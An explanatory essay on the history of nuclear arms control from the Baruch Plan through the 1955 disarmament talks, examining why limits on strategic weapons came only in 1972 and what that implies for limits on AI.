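# Why nuclear arms control came only after the arsenals were built, and what that implies for AI

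## From the Baruch Plan to SALT: the gap to be explained

Nuclear arms control is agreement between rival governments to limit the nuclear weapons they hold or could build. It started on 14 June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, a financier speaking for the United States at the new United Nations, proposed an international authority over atomic energy everywhere. The United States then had nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, failed. The two governments did not agree even to limit the long-range weapons they aimed at each other until May 1972, in the agreements that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). By then they owned about 41,000 nuclear warheads between them.

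People began comparing the two dates almost at once. In August 1972, less than three months after the signing, a committee of the US Congress published a study of the 1946 failure, Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), hoping it would help with the next round of talks. The comparison now also bears on governments' arguments over limits on artificial intelligence. If rivals will limit a technology only once both have built it up, early limits on AI look close to hopeless, but if the nuclear delay had some other cause, they may not.

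### Bombs, warheads and launchers

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus splits and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of those neutrons escape and the reaction stops. Conventional explosives push enough material together, or compress it enough, that each split causes more than one other. The reaction then grows until the material blows itself apart. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium, together called fissile material, are the hardest bomb ingredients to obtain, so much of the early diplomacy was about them and the plants that make them.

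A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. Radiation from the fission explosion compresses and heats a separate charge containing heavy forms of hydrogen, whose nuclei then fuse and release far more energy. Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts hydrogen bombs at roughly 1,000 times the power of fission weapons. That is about right for the largest ones (15 megatons, or 15 million tons of TNT, against about 15 kilotons at Hiroshima) but too high for the typical one. Carnegie also says that both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs by 1953. That date is early for the Soviet Union, whose 1953 device was an intermediate design of about 400 kilotons and whose first true two-stage bomb came in 1955.

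The effect on the American arsenal was still large. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, the number of American weapons roughly doubled between 1953 and 1955, while their combined yield rose about fortyfold, from 73 megatons to 2,880.

A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or other device that fires a missile, and a warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. The numbers of each can differ widely. *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, a short tabulation from the books of two men who served in government at the time, lists 300 American long-range missiles and 1,300 bombers with more than 6,000 warheads, about four for each missile or bomber. The Soviet Union had 296 missiles and heavy bombers and about 300 warheads. The gap later widened because of the MIRV, which puts several warheads on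 one missile and aims each at its own target. A government that accepts a cap on launchers can therefore keep adding warheads, and the 1972 limits on offensive missiles counted launchers.

These are all strategic weapons, meaning they have the range to strike the rival's homeland. Both countries also built thousands of shorter-range weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells and depth charges.

### Three words for restraint

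International control means placing a technology's dangerous materials and plants under an international body, and the Baruch Plan is the standard example. Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Arms control is the broadest term and covers any agreed restraint between rivals on weapons, including limits that leave large forces in place. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, removed no weapons. Testing continued underground, and 54 percent of American tests between 1945 and 1980 came after the treaty, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War*.

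International control failed in 1946, whereas the arms control that succeeded in 1972 was more modest, a ceiling on further growth. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that nobody was seriously thinking about reductions at the time of SALT. Even decades later, Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, arms control agreements had not required anyone to destroy warheads. Part of the 26-year gap may therefore come from comparing something very hard to agree on with something much easier. It is unclear whether a mere ceiling would have fared better in 1946, or what it would have meant to a country with no bombs.

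### The arsenals

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | US warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 8 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,339 | 4 |
| 1972 | 26,516 | 14,478 | 2 |

The American column uses official figures, from the U.S. Department of Energy up to 1961 and from the U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) after that. They include weapons of every range, whether ready or in depot storage, but not retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The 1967 figure is the highest the United States ever reached, as the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) confirms.

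The Soviet column, which appears in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, is an estimate by Robert S. Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and Hans M. Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists. Moscow has never published a series to check it against. The federation still maintains these estimates, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) says they are based on public information, historical records and occasional leaks.

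Comparing the same table's American estimates with the official counts now available gives a rough idea of how far off the Soviet estimates might be. The American estimates are 26 percent too high for 1955, 7 percent too high for 1962 and almost exactly right for 1967. The Soviet programme was harder to observe, so the errors there are probably larger, but they would have to be very large to change the overall pattern.

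Three things in these figures complicate the phrase "after the arsenals were built".

Most of the warheads were not strategic. According to Pentagon counts collected by the NRDC, the United States had 4,500 strategic warheads in October 1967 and 5,700 in mid-1972, while the Soviet Union had 1,000 and 2,500 on those dates. The warheads relevant to SALT numbered about 8,200 in mid-1972, a fifth of the 41,000. Both countries' strategic stocks grew over this period, even while the total American stockpile fell.

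The date of the American arsenal's peak depends on the measure. Total yield peaked in 1960 at about 20,500 megatons, and the number of warheads peaked seven years later. By 1972 the yield had fallen to about 8,500 megatons without any treaty requiring it, as the Air Force and Navy replaced a few huge bombs with many smaller warheads.

The Soviet arsenal was far from complete when Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the United States six to ten years ahead in the build-up, and CNDP reproduces estimates that the Soviet stockpile reached 45,000 warheads in 1986, three times its size at the signing. Measured in warheads, the limits therefore came after the American build-up but in the middle of the Soviet one. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles by the end of the 1960s, so it is fairer to say of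 launchers that arms control came only after the arsenals were built.

### The agreements, 1946 to 1972

Talks on the Baruch Plan dragged on for more than three years. Wu records that the two sides' opening positions hardly moved, that the UN commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and that the discussions stopped in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet test. The next serious effort came in the mid-1950s. These are the main agreements that followed:

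- 1957: Governments found the International Atomic Energy Agency to promote civil nuclear power and check that material under its safeguards does not go to weapons.
- 1959: The Antarctic Treaty keeps military bases and nuclear explosions out of Antarctica.
- June 1963: Washington and Moscow agree on a direct emergency link, the "hotline".
- August 1963: The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space.
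- January 1967: The Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit.
- February 1967: Latin American governments agree to keep nuclear weapons out of their region.
- 1968: The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits countries without nuclear weapons to stay without them.
- February 1971: The Seabed Treaty forbids nuclear weapons on the ocean floor outside coastal waters.
- September 1971: The two superpowers agree on steps against accidental nuclear war.
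- April 1972: The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons.
- May 1972: SALT limits defences against missiles and freezes the number of long-range missile launchers.

These agreements imposed a fair amount of restraint in a period when arms control supposedly had to wait, but only the last one capped weapons with which either superpower was threatening the other's homeland. The earlier ones covered places where neither had deployed such weapons, ways of testing them, other countries' bombs, and accidents. The question is therefore why limits on *strategic* weapons came so late.

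### Three readings of "only after"

The strongest reading is that large arsenals were necessary. On this view, countries could not have agreed to limit strategic weapons while stocks were small, because agreement depended on something that only a large stock provides. One candidate is slack, meaning that a country with thousands of warheads can tolerate a rival hiding fifty, which a country with nine cannot do.

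A milder reading is that large arsenals made arms control easier. They removed obstacles that something else might also have removed, or that determined leaders might have overcome by making greater sacrifices.

It is also possible that arsenals and limits both just took time. Factories needed two decades to build the warheads. Over the same period, governments developed satellites that could count missile silos, and diplomats learned how to negotiate about missiles. If time was the only obstacle, limits would have arrived around 1972 even with a tenth of the weapons.

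The dates alone cannot show why arms control came when it did, because there was only one rivalry and nearly everything relevant rose together. The effect of equality is especially hard to separate from that of size. Between 1955 and 1972, the American lead shrank from twelve to one to less than two to one. Two countries with 200 warheads each would have been as equal as two with 20,000, so anyone who attributes arms control to the size of the arsenals has to show that equality was not the cause.

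Other evidence could distinguish between the readings. One clear case of rivals capping a strategic weapon they both wanted, before they had built it in quantity, would refute the claim that arsenals had to come first. A near-agreement while arsenals were small would also count against that claim, if some small and plausible change would have secured it. Records of officials who rejected a ceiling because stocks were low, then dropped that objection as stocks grew, would support the claim. If arsenals only helped, there should be occasional early limits, reached with more political difficulty or more intrusive inspection, and easier ones later. If arsenals and arms control both merely took time, limits should closely follow some other change, regardless of the number of warheads.

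Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, develops that last possibility. In this account, Washington and Moscow used the agreements of 1963, 1968 and 1972 to contain political dangers they shared: a West German bomb, the spread of nuclear weapons to poorer countries, and growing unrest among their own allies. The test ban became possible after the Cuban missile crisis because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given up on confrontation. The explanation involves no threshold in warheads, but the arsenals still matter in it. Cameron reports that by 1963 President Kennedy understood that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit Soviet retaliation, and that a rough balance of terror later calmed fears of war and gave the allies room to go their own way. Some of the politics therefore resulted from the weapons, which makes it harder to conclude cleanly that "it merely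 took time".

### The candidate explanations

Six explanations recur, and more than one of them could be true.

- Who disarms first: the country with bombs would not give them up before controls were working, and the country without them would not accept controls while its rival kept the bombs.
- Unaccountable material: once both sides had made fissile material for years, no inspector could be sure of finding a hidden stock, so abolition became impossible to check while limits on large, visible launchers did not.
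- Experience: leaders and their advisers had to live with the weapons for some years before they understood what the weapons could do and which limits were worth having.
- Crises: the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba frightened both governments into agreements they had previously put off.
- Saturation: when existing warheads already covered the worthwhile targets, further ones added little, and giving them up cost little.
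- Sufficiency: a government could accept a ceiling only after deciding that the force it had was enough for its purposes, even if the rival could build more.

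## The Baruch Plan and the problem of who disarms first

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so any plan to abolish them had to settle when the Americans would give theirs up. But the American plan began as a technical study by a group that would have preferred to leave this question to the diplomats.

### Why inspection alone would not do

In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Their nuclear physicist, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had run the laboratory that designed the first bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), published in March, set out the group's scheme and soon became known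 as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious approach they had started from, in which every government would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Reactor fuel and bombs require the same ore and much the same plants for most of the process. An inspector in a legal plant would therefore have to work out what its owners intended, or notice a little material missing from a large lawful flow.

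The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium enrichment plant. These inspectors would have to read meters, question people, and keep track of where scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would take such a dreary job. Those who did would soon fall behind the science, and they could not search sensibly for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. However many inspectors there were, a government that suspected its rival of cheating would also have a strong reason to start cheating itself.

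### An authority that owns the mines

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could keep activities the consultants considered safe, such as medical tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors.

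This removed the need to judge intentions. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a uranium mine with any other owner is a violation, whatever the owner says it is for. The consultants called such a violation a "red light". A secret programme would have to go from ore through several huge plants to a finished weapon, with every step illegal, and they thought nobody could hide an effort on that scale.

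The consultants also considered what would happen if a government sent its army to seize a plant. The Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it, so they wanted plants and stockpiles spread among countries in a "strategic balance". If a government seized those on its own soil, its rivals would still have similar ones on theirs. According to Wu, the consultants expected a country to need about a year after such a seizure to make a threatening number of bombs. Lilienthal conceded that the plan amounted to a warning device, but argued that absolute security was unattainable.

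Two of the technical assumptions turned out badly. The consultants' "safe" power reactors depended on denaturing, or contaminating the fuel so that it could still run a reactor but not make a practical bomb. Wu notes that twenty-five years later nobody had demonstrated this in practice. The consultants also expected rich uranium ore to be confined to a few places, but Summerscales (2026) reports in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s prospectors had found too much of it for control of the mines to be workable. The Authority's job would therefore have been larger and more intrusive than its designers imagined. Its rule against private or national enrichment plants would still have made sense, because such plants were few and enormous.

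### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko proposed

President Truman gave the job of presenting the plan to Baruch, who had no wish to be, in his words, a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. Most of the scheme survived in his June speech, with these changes:

- Baruch added punishments for specified violations, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out.
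- No country could veto a punishment. In the UN Security Council, each of the five permanent members can normally block a decision, and Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy.
- American bombs would go only once controls were working. Acheson's committee had left the date open, noting that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs "at some stage".
- The Authority would have "dominion" over uranium in the ground, a vaguer term than ownership, which mining companies and Baruch's own advisers disliked.

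The veto clause caused the most trouble and probably added the least security. Baruch argued that a violator might be months from a bomb, leaving no time for debate. But seriously punishing a great power meant war, and countries willing to fight it were unlikely to wait for the Security Council's permission. Baruch's delegation later pointed out that the UN Charter already allowed self-defence. Only a year before Baruch's proposal, Wu recounts, the American government had insisted on having a veto because it would not let other countries order its troops into action. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the punishments as unworkable, and Eisenhower and Nimitz, two of the military chiefs Baruch consulted, also had doubts.

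Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. Governments would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months. They would also pass laws punishing violations by their own citizens. One committee would then study the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to ensure compliance. The veto would stay. Gromyko gave almost no details about controls, which may have been deliberate.

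### The exchange, step by step

Acheson's committee had seen the importance of timing before Baruch did. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser to the president, pointed out that the United States was sending its army home while the Soviet Union kept its own, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out to show how Americans would fare if somebody double-crossed them. The consultants thought it was bad tactics to write distrust into the plan, and reluctantly added a section on the transition. In it, Barnard and colleagues argued that the timing might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked.

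The Americans never produced a full timetable. The stages that the committee and the consultants described would have gone roughly as follows.

1. During the talks, the United States discloses enough theory for other governments to judge the plan. The Soviet Union gives up nothing and learns some physics. Acheson's committee estimated that this might save a capable country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. If the talks then fail, the United States has lost that much of its lead and cannot get it back.
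2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and takes over the mines. The Soviet Union has to admit foreign geologists and give up the ore that its own bomb programme needs. The United States gives up its ore too, along with most of the remaining science, but it already has bombs and a stock of fissile material. It also learns where Soviet deposits are, and probably a good deal about Soviet industry. If the Americans stop here, the Soviet Union has exposed its territory and halted its programme while still facing American bombs. If the Soviets stop, the Americans have their warning and their bombs.
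3. The Authority takes over the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and builds similar ones elsewhere. The United States gives up legal control and a lot of practical know-how, and Soviet engineers learn from working with the Authority. If the Americans stop here, they can take back the plants on their soil. If the Soviets stop, they can seize any that the Authority has built on theirs, but they are still about a year from having useful numbers of bombs, and the Americans have theirs already.
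4. The United States hands over its weapon designs and disposes of its bombs. The Soviet Union has little left to give up. From now on either country could break out in about a year. The Americans would have more experience of building bombs, and the Soviets would have the larger army.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union takes nearly all the risk until the last stage, apart from the risk the United States takes by disclosing information early on. Gromyko's sequence shifts the risk to the United States.

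1. Every government renounces the bomb, and the United States destroys its stock within three months. The Soviet Union has no bombs to destroy, so it gives only a promise. Neither government learns much, since no inspectors are in place to confirm that the Americans have destroyed everything or that the Soviets have stopped work. If the Soviets carry on in secret, they may become the only country with finished bombs.
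2. The committees work out controls, and the Soviet Union opens its plants to whatever inspection they agree. If it refuses, the United States has no bombs left to bargain with. Wu reports that the Soviet side itself acknowledged that a second agreement might never follow the first.

The American risk in this version was smaller than it looks, because the hard part of making a bomb is producing the fissile material. When the commission argued over the meaning of "destruction" in 1947, the Soviet delegate agreed that the material inside the bombs should be kept for peaceful use. If the United States had kept its material and plants, it could have rebuilt a few bombs fairly quickly. That would have protected the Americans if the Soviet Union cheated, but it also means the sequence Gromyko proposed would not have made the Soviet Union much safer.

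The disagreement would have arisen even between governments that sincerely wanted to abolish the bomb. Suppose each values a controlled, bomb-free world at V more than an arms race, and that whichever goes first suffers a loss L, also measured against an arms race, if the other then stops. If it thinks the other will finish the bargain with probability p, going first is worthwhile only when

pV > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(V + L).

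If giving something up and getting nothing in return is four times as bad as a successful deal is good, the country that moves first needs to be more than 80 percent sure that the other will do its part. The country that moves second doesn't need this confidence, because it gets what it wanted before it gives anything up. So the country with the bombs asks for controls to come before disarmament, and the country without them asks for the reverse. Each would ask for this whether or not it was honest, so neither could learn much from the other's proposal about whether it was sincere.

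Countries usually solve the problem of who disarms first by disarming in small steps. Two countries with a thousand bombs each can scrap ten at a time and lose little if the other stops. This wasn't possible in 1946, because the Soviet Union had no bombs to scrap. It could offer access to its territory and an end to its bomb programme, which are hard to divide into small steps. The two sides also couldn't act at the same moment, because dismantling the nine American bombs would have been quick, while building a worldwide control system would have taken years.

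### What Stalin's files show

All this assumes that both governments wanted the end result. There is some direct evidence of what the Soviet government wanted, mostly cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from late 1946. The historian David Holloway discussed them in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020).

On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin told an American journalist on 28 October that strict international control was necessary, but the proposal Molotov presented the next day still did not mention such control. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking this omission and suggested adding a point about permanent control and special inspection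 bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that inspection of atomic energy be kept separate from inspection of ordinary arms, since inspection of ordinary arms would be temporary.

The Soviet Union publicly moved towards inspection because its position looked weak in debate. Holloway warns that the Soviet leaders' close attention to the talks does not show that they thought agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. Criticising Baruch's plan while offering a respectable alternative served the second aim whether or not the talks led to an agreement.

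Holloway also quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he had no doubt Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. The recollection is late, but evidence from the time supports it. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that in October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control.

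Gromyko also said that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons. Stalin may therefore have been determined to have a bomb partly because he thought the Americans would never reach the last stage of their own plan, when they were supposed to disarm. He had some grounds for thinking so. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. That same month, with the talks barely under way, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the American administration had lost any hope in international control by the middle of that year, and that failure was overdetermined. A better timetable would still have had to win over two governments that each expected the other to cheat, and the Soviet government probably wanted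 the bomb regardless.

### The vote and the end of the commission

In July 1946 Gromyko told a committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission that the Soviet government could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part. The delegates then turned to their scientists, who reported in the autumn that they saw no technical reason why control should be impossible. This did not help much, because the scientists had not studied whether control was politically feasible.

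Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. On 31 December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American plan. The vote had no practical effect, because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets had secured this a year earlier by insisting that the commission answer to the Council on security matters. Baruch and his team resigned soon after the vote.

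In March 1947 the Council sent the problem back to the commission, and the Soviet position then shifted a little. Soviet delegates proposed letting the control body take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and accepted periodic inspections of declared plants. They refused to have inspectors permanently stationed in their country and offered almost nothing on how to find undeclared plants. The commission's majority found this inadequate. The Soviet Union had abstained on the commission's first report, and in September it voted against the second.

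The following summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all the commission's reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but had no power to impose it. At the Assembly's insistence, the delegates kept talking until November 1949.

### Which obstacles came from the bombs

We can separate the effect of the arsenals from the effect of the rivalry by imagining that the United States and the Soviet Union each had 200 bombs in 1946 and distrusted each other just as much.

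The argument over who disarms first would have been much easier to settle if both the United States and the Soviet Union had had bombs. Each could have matched the other's reductions, and neither would have had to stop its programme while its rival held a monopoly. The small size of the American arsenal made the problem worse, because a country with nine bombs had no surplus to scrap as a gesture, and a rival that secretly built nine would have caught up completely.

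The Soviet refusal to let foreigners inspect the country would have remained. Soviet secrecy was much older than the bomb, and the government had other reasons for it besides hiding a weapons programme, such as concealing how badly the war had damaged the country. The quarrel over the veto would also have remained, because the Soviet Union was heavily outnumbered at the UN and any international authority was likely to have an unfriendly majority. When John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, suggested using the plan to open up Soviet society, Acheson discouraged the idea because atomic talks could not resolve the basic quarrel between the two countries.

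The United States relied on bombs to offset the Soviet army both because the two countries were rivals in Europe and because the bombs gave it an advantage the Soviets lacked. Without the rivalry, the size of the Soviet army would have mattered less. If each side had had 200 bombs, the United States would have lost that advantage, though its government might still have wanted the bombs as a deterrent.

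A ceiling would have avoided the problem of reaching zero, but in 1946 it would have frozen the American monopoly, and a country that is behind has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it there. The Soviet response to a milder limit suggests that Moscow would have rejected a ceiling. In November 1948, officials drafting instructions for the Soviet delegation took the position that a proposed system of quotas for atomic production was no use without a ban on the weapons (Digital Archive, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*).

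The problem of who disarms first therefore helps to explain why abolition failed in 1946 and why a simple ceiling was not an easy substitute. It explains much less about the following decades. The American monopoly ended in 1949, and by 1955 the Soviet Union had about 200 warheads. The Americans were still far ahead, which made equal reductions awkward, but both governments now had enough bombs to trade some away. They did not limit their strategic weapons until 1972.

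## Unaccountable material and the 1955 talks

Once both countries had bombs, they could in principle have scrapped them in matching steps. But a government that gave up its last bombs would face a new risk, that its rival had kept some. To rule this out, it would need to know how much fissile material the rival had ever made, and each year of production made that harder to work out. The Soviet government acknowledged this problem in May 1955, and later that month American officials discussed giving up on abolition.

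### Why the books don't balance

Material accounting means checking a government's declared stocks of fissile material against an estimate of what it has produced. An auditor adds up everything the government made or acquired, subtracts everything it used, lost or gave away, and compares the result with what is in storage. The gap between the two is called the "inventory difference".

The US government has done this for its own plutonium, with all its records to hand. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012), the government produced and acquired 111.7 tonnes up to 2009. Nuclear explosions, radioactive decay, fission in reactors, waste and transfers account for 14 tonnes, which should leave almost 98, but the inventory is only 95.4. The missing 2.4 tonnes are about 2 percent of the total and would be enough for roughly 400 bombs like the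 one dropped on Nagasaki, which contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

The missing plutonium probably has an innocent explanation. The department thinks much of it was discarded as waste, in larger amounts than staff recorded at the time. Contractors recovered 0.4 tonnes that the accounts had listed as missing when they closed the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado and cleared out buildings at Hanford.

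Errors like this occur at every stage. Engineers can calculate how much plutonium a reactor should have made from its power and running time, but chemists at the separation plant then recover a slightly different amount. Some sticks to pipes and filters, and some leaves in sludge that is hard to measure. The worst uncertainties date from before 1970, when instruments were poorer and clerks kept the accounts on paper. British auditors found similar gaps of 0.29 tonnes of plutonium and 0.22 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. They blamed missing records and early measurement errors (Wood, Reid and colleagues, *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, 2014).

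Outsiders have much less information about Russia, which has never published an official history of its production. Independent estimates collected by Wood and colleagues put its stock at 128 tonnes of weapons plutonium, plus or minus 8, and 737 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, plus or minus 120. At 25 kilograms a bomb, the uncertainty about the uranium alone is equivalent to 4,800 bombs. Access to Russian plants and records would narrow the range, but the American and British audits suggest that a gap would remain even if Russian officials hid nothing.

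### How many bombs an error could hide

A simple formula gives the size of the problem:

bombs that could be hidden = cumulative production × fractional uncertainty ÷ material per bomb

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors can establish how much nuclear material a country has produced to within 5 percent, and that a bomb takes 20 kilograms. If the country has made 20 tonnes, the inspectors could be wrong by 1 tonne, enough for 50 bombs. If it has made 500 tonnes, they could be wrong by 25 tonnes, enough for 1,250. In 1946, when the United States had nine bombs, 5 percent of the material in them would have made less than half a bomb.

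The growth may be less steep than this. The formula assumes that all the errors are in the same direction, as they might be if a government had falsified its records or every plant had used the same faulty method. If the 500 tonnes came from 25 plants, each with its own independent error of 5 percent, the errors would partly cancel, leaving a total uncertainty of about 5 tonnes, or 250 bombs. That is still five times as many as could be hidden at one such plant.

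Delay made verified abolition impossible but left limits possible, because a country with a large arsenal can tolerate a rival's hidden stock, while a disarmed country cannot. Good faith would not have made abolition verifiable, since other governments could not distinguish an honest government with a 2 percent gap in its accounts from a dishonest one.

Physicists have since learned to recover some of the lost information. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed checking declarations against physical evidence in old reactors and enrichment plants. The neutrons that create plutonium in a graphite reactor also alter trace impurities in the graphite, so the isotope ratios of those impurities indicate how much plutonium the reactor made over its life. Wood and colleagues report errors below 2 percent for well-documented graphite reactors. Methods for enriched uranium, where the Russian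 uncertainty is largest, are much less developed. Graphite measurements also can't show where the plutonium went afterwards, and anyone trying to trace AI chips already in circulation would face a similar problem.

### The Soviet proposal of 10 May

Applying the same illustrative 5 percent to the arsenals of 1955 gives around 120 hidden American bombs and 10 hidden Soviet ones. By this measure the Soviets had more reason to worry, but the Americans knew so little about Soviet production that their uncertainty was probably far above 5 percent.

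American, Soviet, British, French and Canadian delegates held the 1955 talks in private, in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. Moscow had spent years demanding an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons, much as Gromyko had in 1946. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, date the shift away from this demand to September 1954, when the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky agreed to negotiate on a British and French plan for disarming in stages. The Soviets returned to their old demand in February 1955 and dropped it again in March.

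On 10 May the Soviets went much further. They accepted the Western ceilings on troops, which were 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. They also accepted a single control body and agreed that nuclear weapons should be abolished after most of the cuts in conventional forces. They proposed a halt to nuclear tests, which no great power had done before. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said that "the whole thing looks too good to be true".

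To some extent it was. The Soviets wanted to complete the programme in two years, close all foreign bases, and leave violations to the Security Council, where they had a veto. They still would not let inspectors go wherever the inspectors thought necessary. Their proposal also contained a long passage on control that undermined the rest. The Soviets argued that governments distrusted each other too much to open their basic industries to foreigners, and that a government could in any case make bombs secretly because "there are possibilities beyond the reach of international control". Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, was blunter the next day: "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control."

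If Bulganin was right, nobody could verify the complete nuclear ban that his own government was proposing. As a partial answer, the Soviets proposed stationing inspectors at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to raise the alarm if an army was preparing to attack. Those preparations would be easier to see than violations of the ban.

### Stassen's review

In March, President Eisenhower had appointed Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, to review American disarmament policy. Stassen presented his first full report to the National Security Council on 26 May, sixteen days after the Soviet proposal. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) contains the minutes.

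Stassen recommended that the United States stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons and instead try to level off the development of bombers and missiles. He also recommended inspection to warn of a surprise attack. Under his plan, each country would announce flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance, so that an unannounced movement would signal hostile intent. Eisenhower largely agreed that a ban on nuclear weapons had little chance of removing the danger. He wanted more attention to planes, submarines and intercontinental missiles, and thought an international commission should be able to put radar in any country.

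Vice President Nixon pointed out that an agreement would eventually have to include communist China. Stassen replied that a deal with the Soviet Union alone would be enough for the first five or ten years. The United States would keep its nuclear weapons during that time, he said, so it would not be particularly worried if the Soviets smuggled a few bombs to the Chinese.

The council did not adopt the plan but sent it to the departments for comment. Even so, a senior American official had proposed restraining the means of delivery seventeen years before SALT. The practical difficulty was checking compliance, which Stassen's staff thought by December might require 20,000 to 30,000 observers on the ground. In *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, Henry Cabot Lodge told Stassen that this was far more than he had expected and asked whether the Defense Department could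 reduce the number.

### Open Skies and the American reservation

The Western governments had adjourned the subcommittee on 18 May, over Soviet protests, to wait for a summit in Geneva. Bulganin presented a revised Soviet plan there in July. He left out the two-year deadline, the demand to close foreign bases, and the awkward passage about secret bombs. He added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 troops for smaller countries, which would have ruled out the West German army of 500,000 that NATO was planning.

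The Western leaders at Geneva did not mention the proposals their own delegates had defended that spring. Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, suggested instead that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. The plan, which became known as Open Skies, involved no cuts and no count of warheads, but it would have made a surprise attack harder to prepare. Soviet officials objected that the flights would be used for spying, and in November Foreign Minister Molotov said aerial photography might be acceptable in the final stage of disarmament.

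On 6 September Stassen told the reconvened subcommittee that his government was placing a "reservation" on all the positions it had taken before the summit. He and the other Western delegates called for more research into the problems of control, including those the Soviets had raised in May. The Soviet admission about secret bombs had given the Americans a respectable reason to stop discussing abolition. According to Lodge, the reservation applied particularly to cuts in conventional forces, the prohibition and reduction of nuclear weapons, and the order in which these would happen. The Soviets had just moved towards the Western position on most of these subjects.

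| Subject | Spring 1955 | After the Geneva summit |
|---|---|---|
| Troop ceilings | The West proposes them and Moscow accepts | Washington reserves its position; Moscow adds low ceilings for smaller countries |
| Nuclear weapons | The West proposes abolition after cuts in ordinary forces; Moscow accepts roughly that timing | Washington reserves its position |
| Nuclear tests | Moscow proposes an early halt | Washington refuses a halt outside a wider agreement |
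| Inspection | The West wants access wherever inspectors need it; Moscow offers fixed posts | Washington offers Open Skies, and later accepts the Soviet posts alongside it; Moscow objects to Open Skies |
| Foreign bases | Moscow wants them closed by the end of 1957 | Moscow drops the demand |

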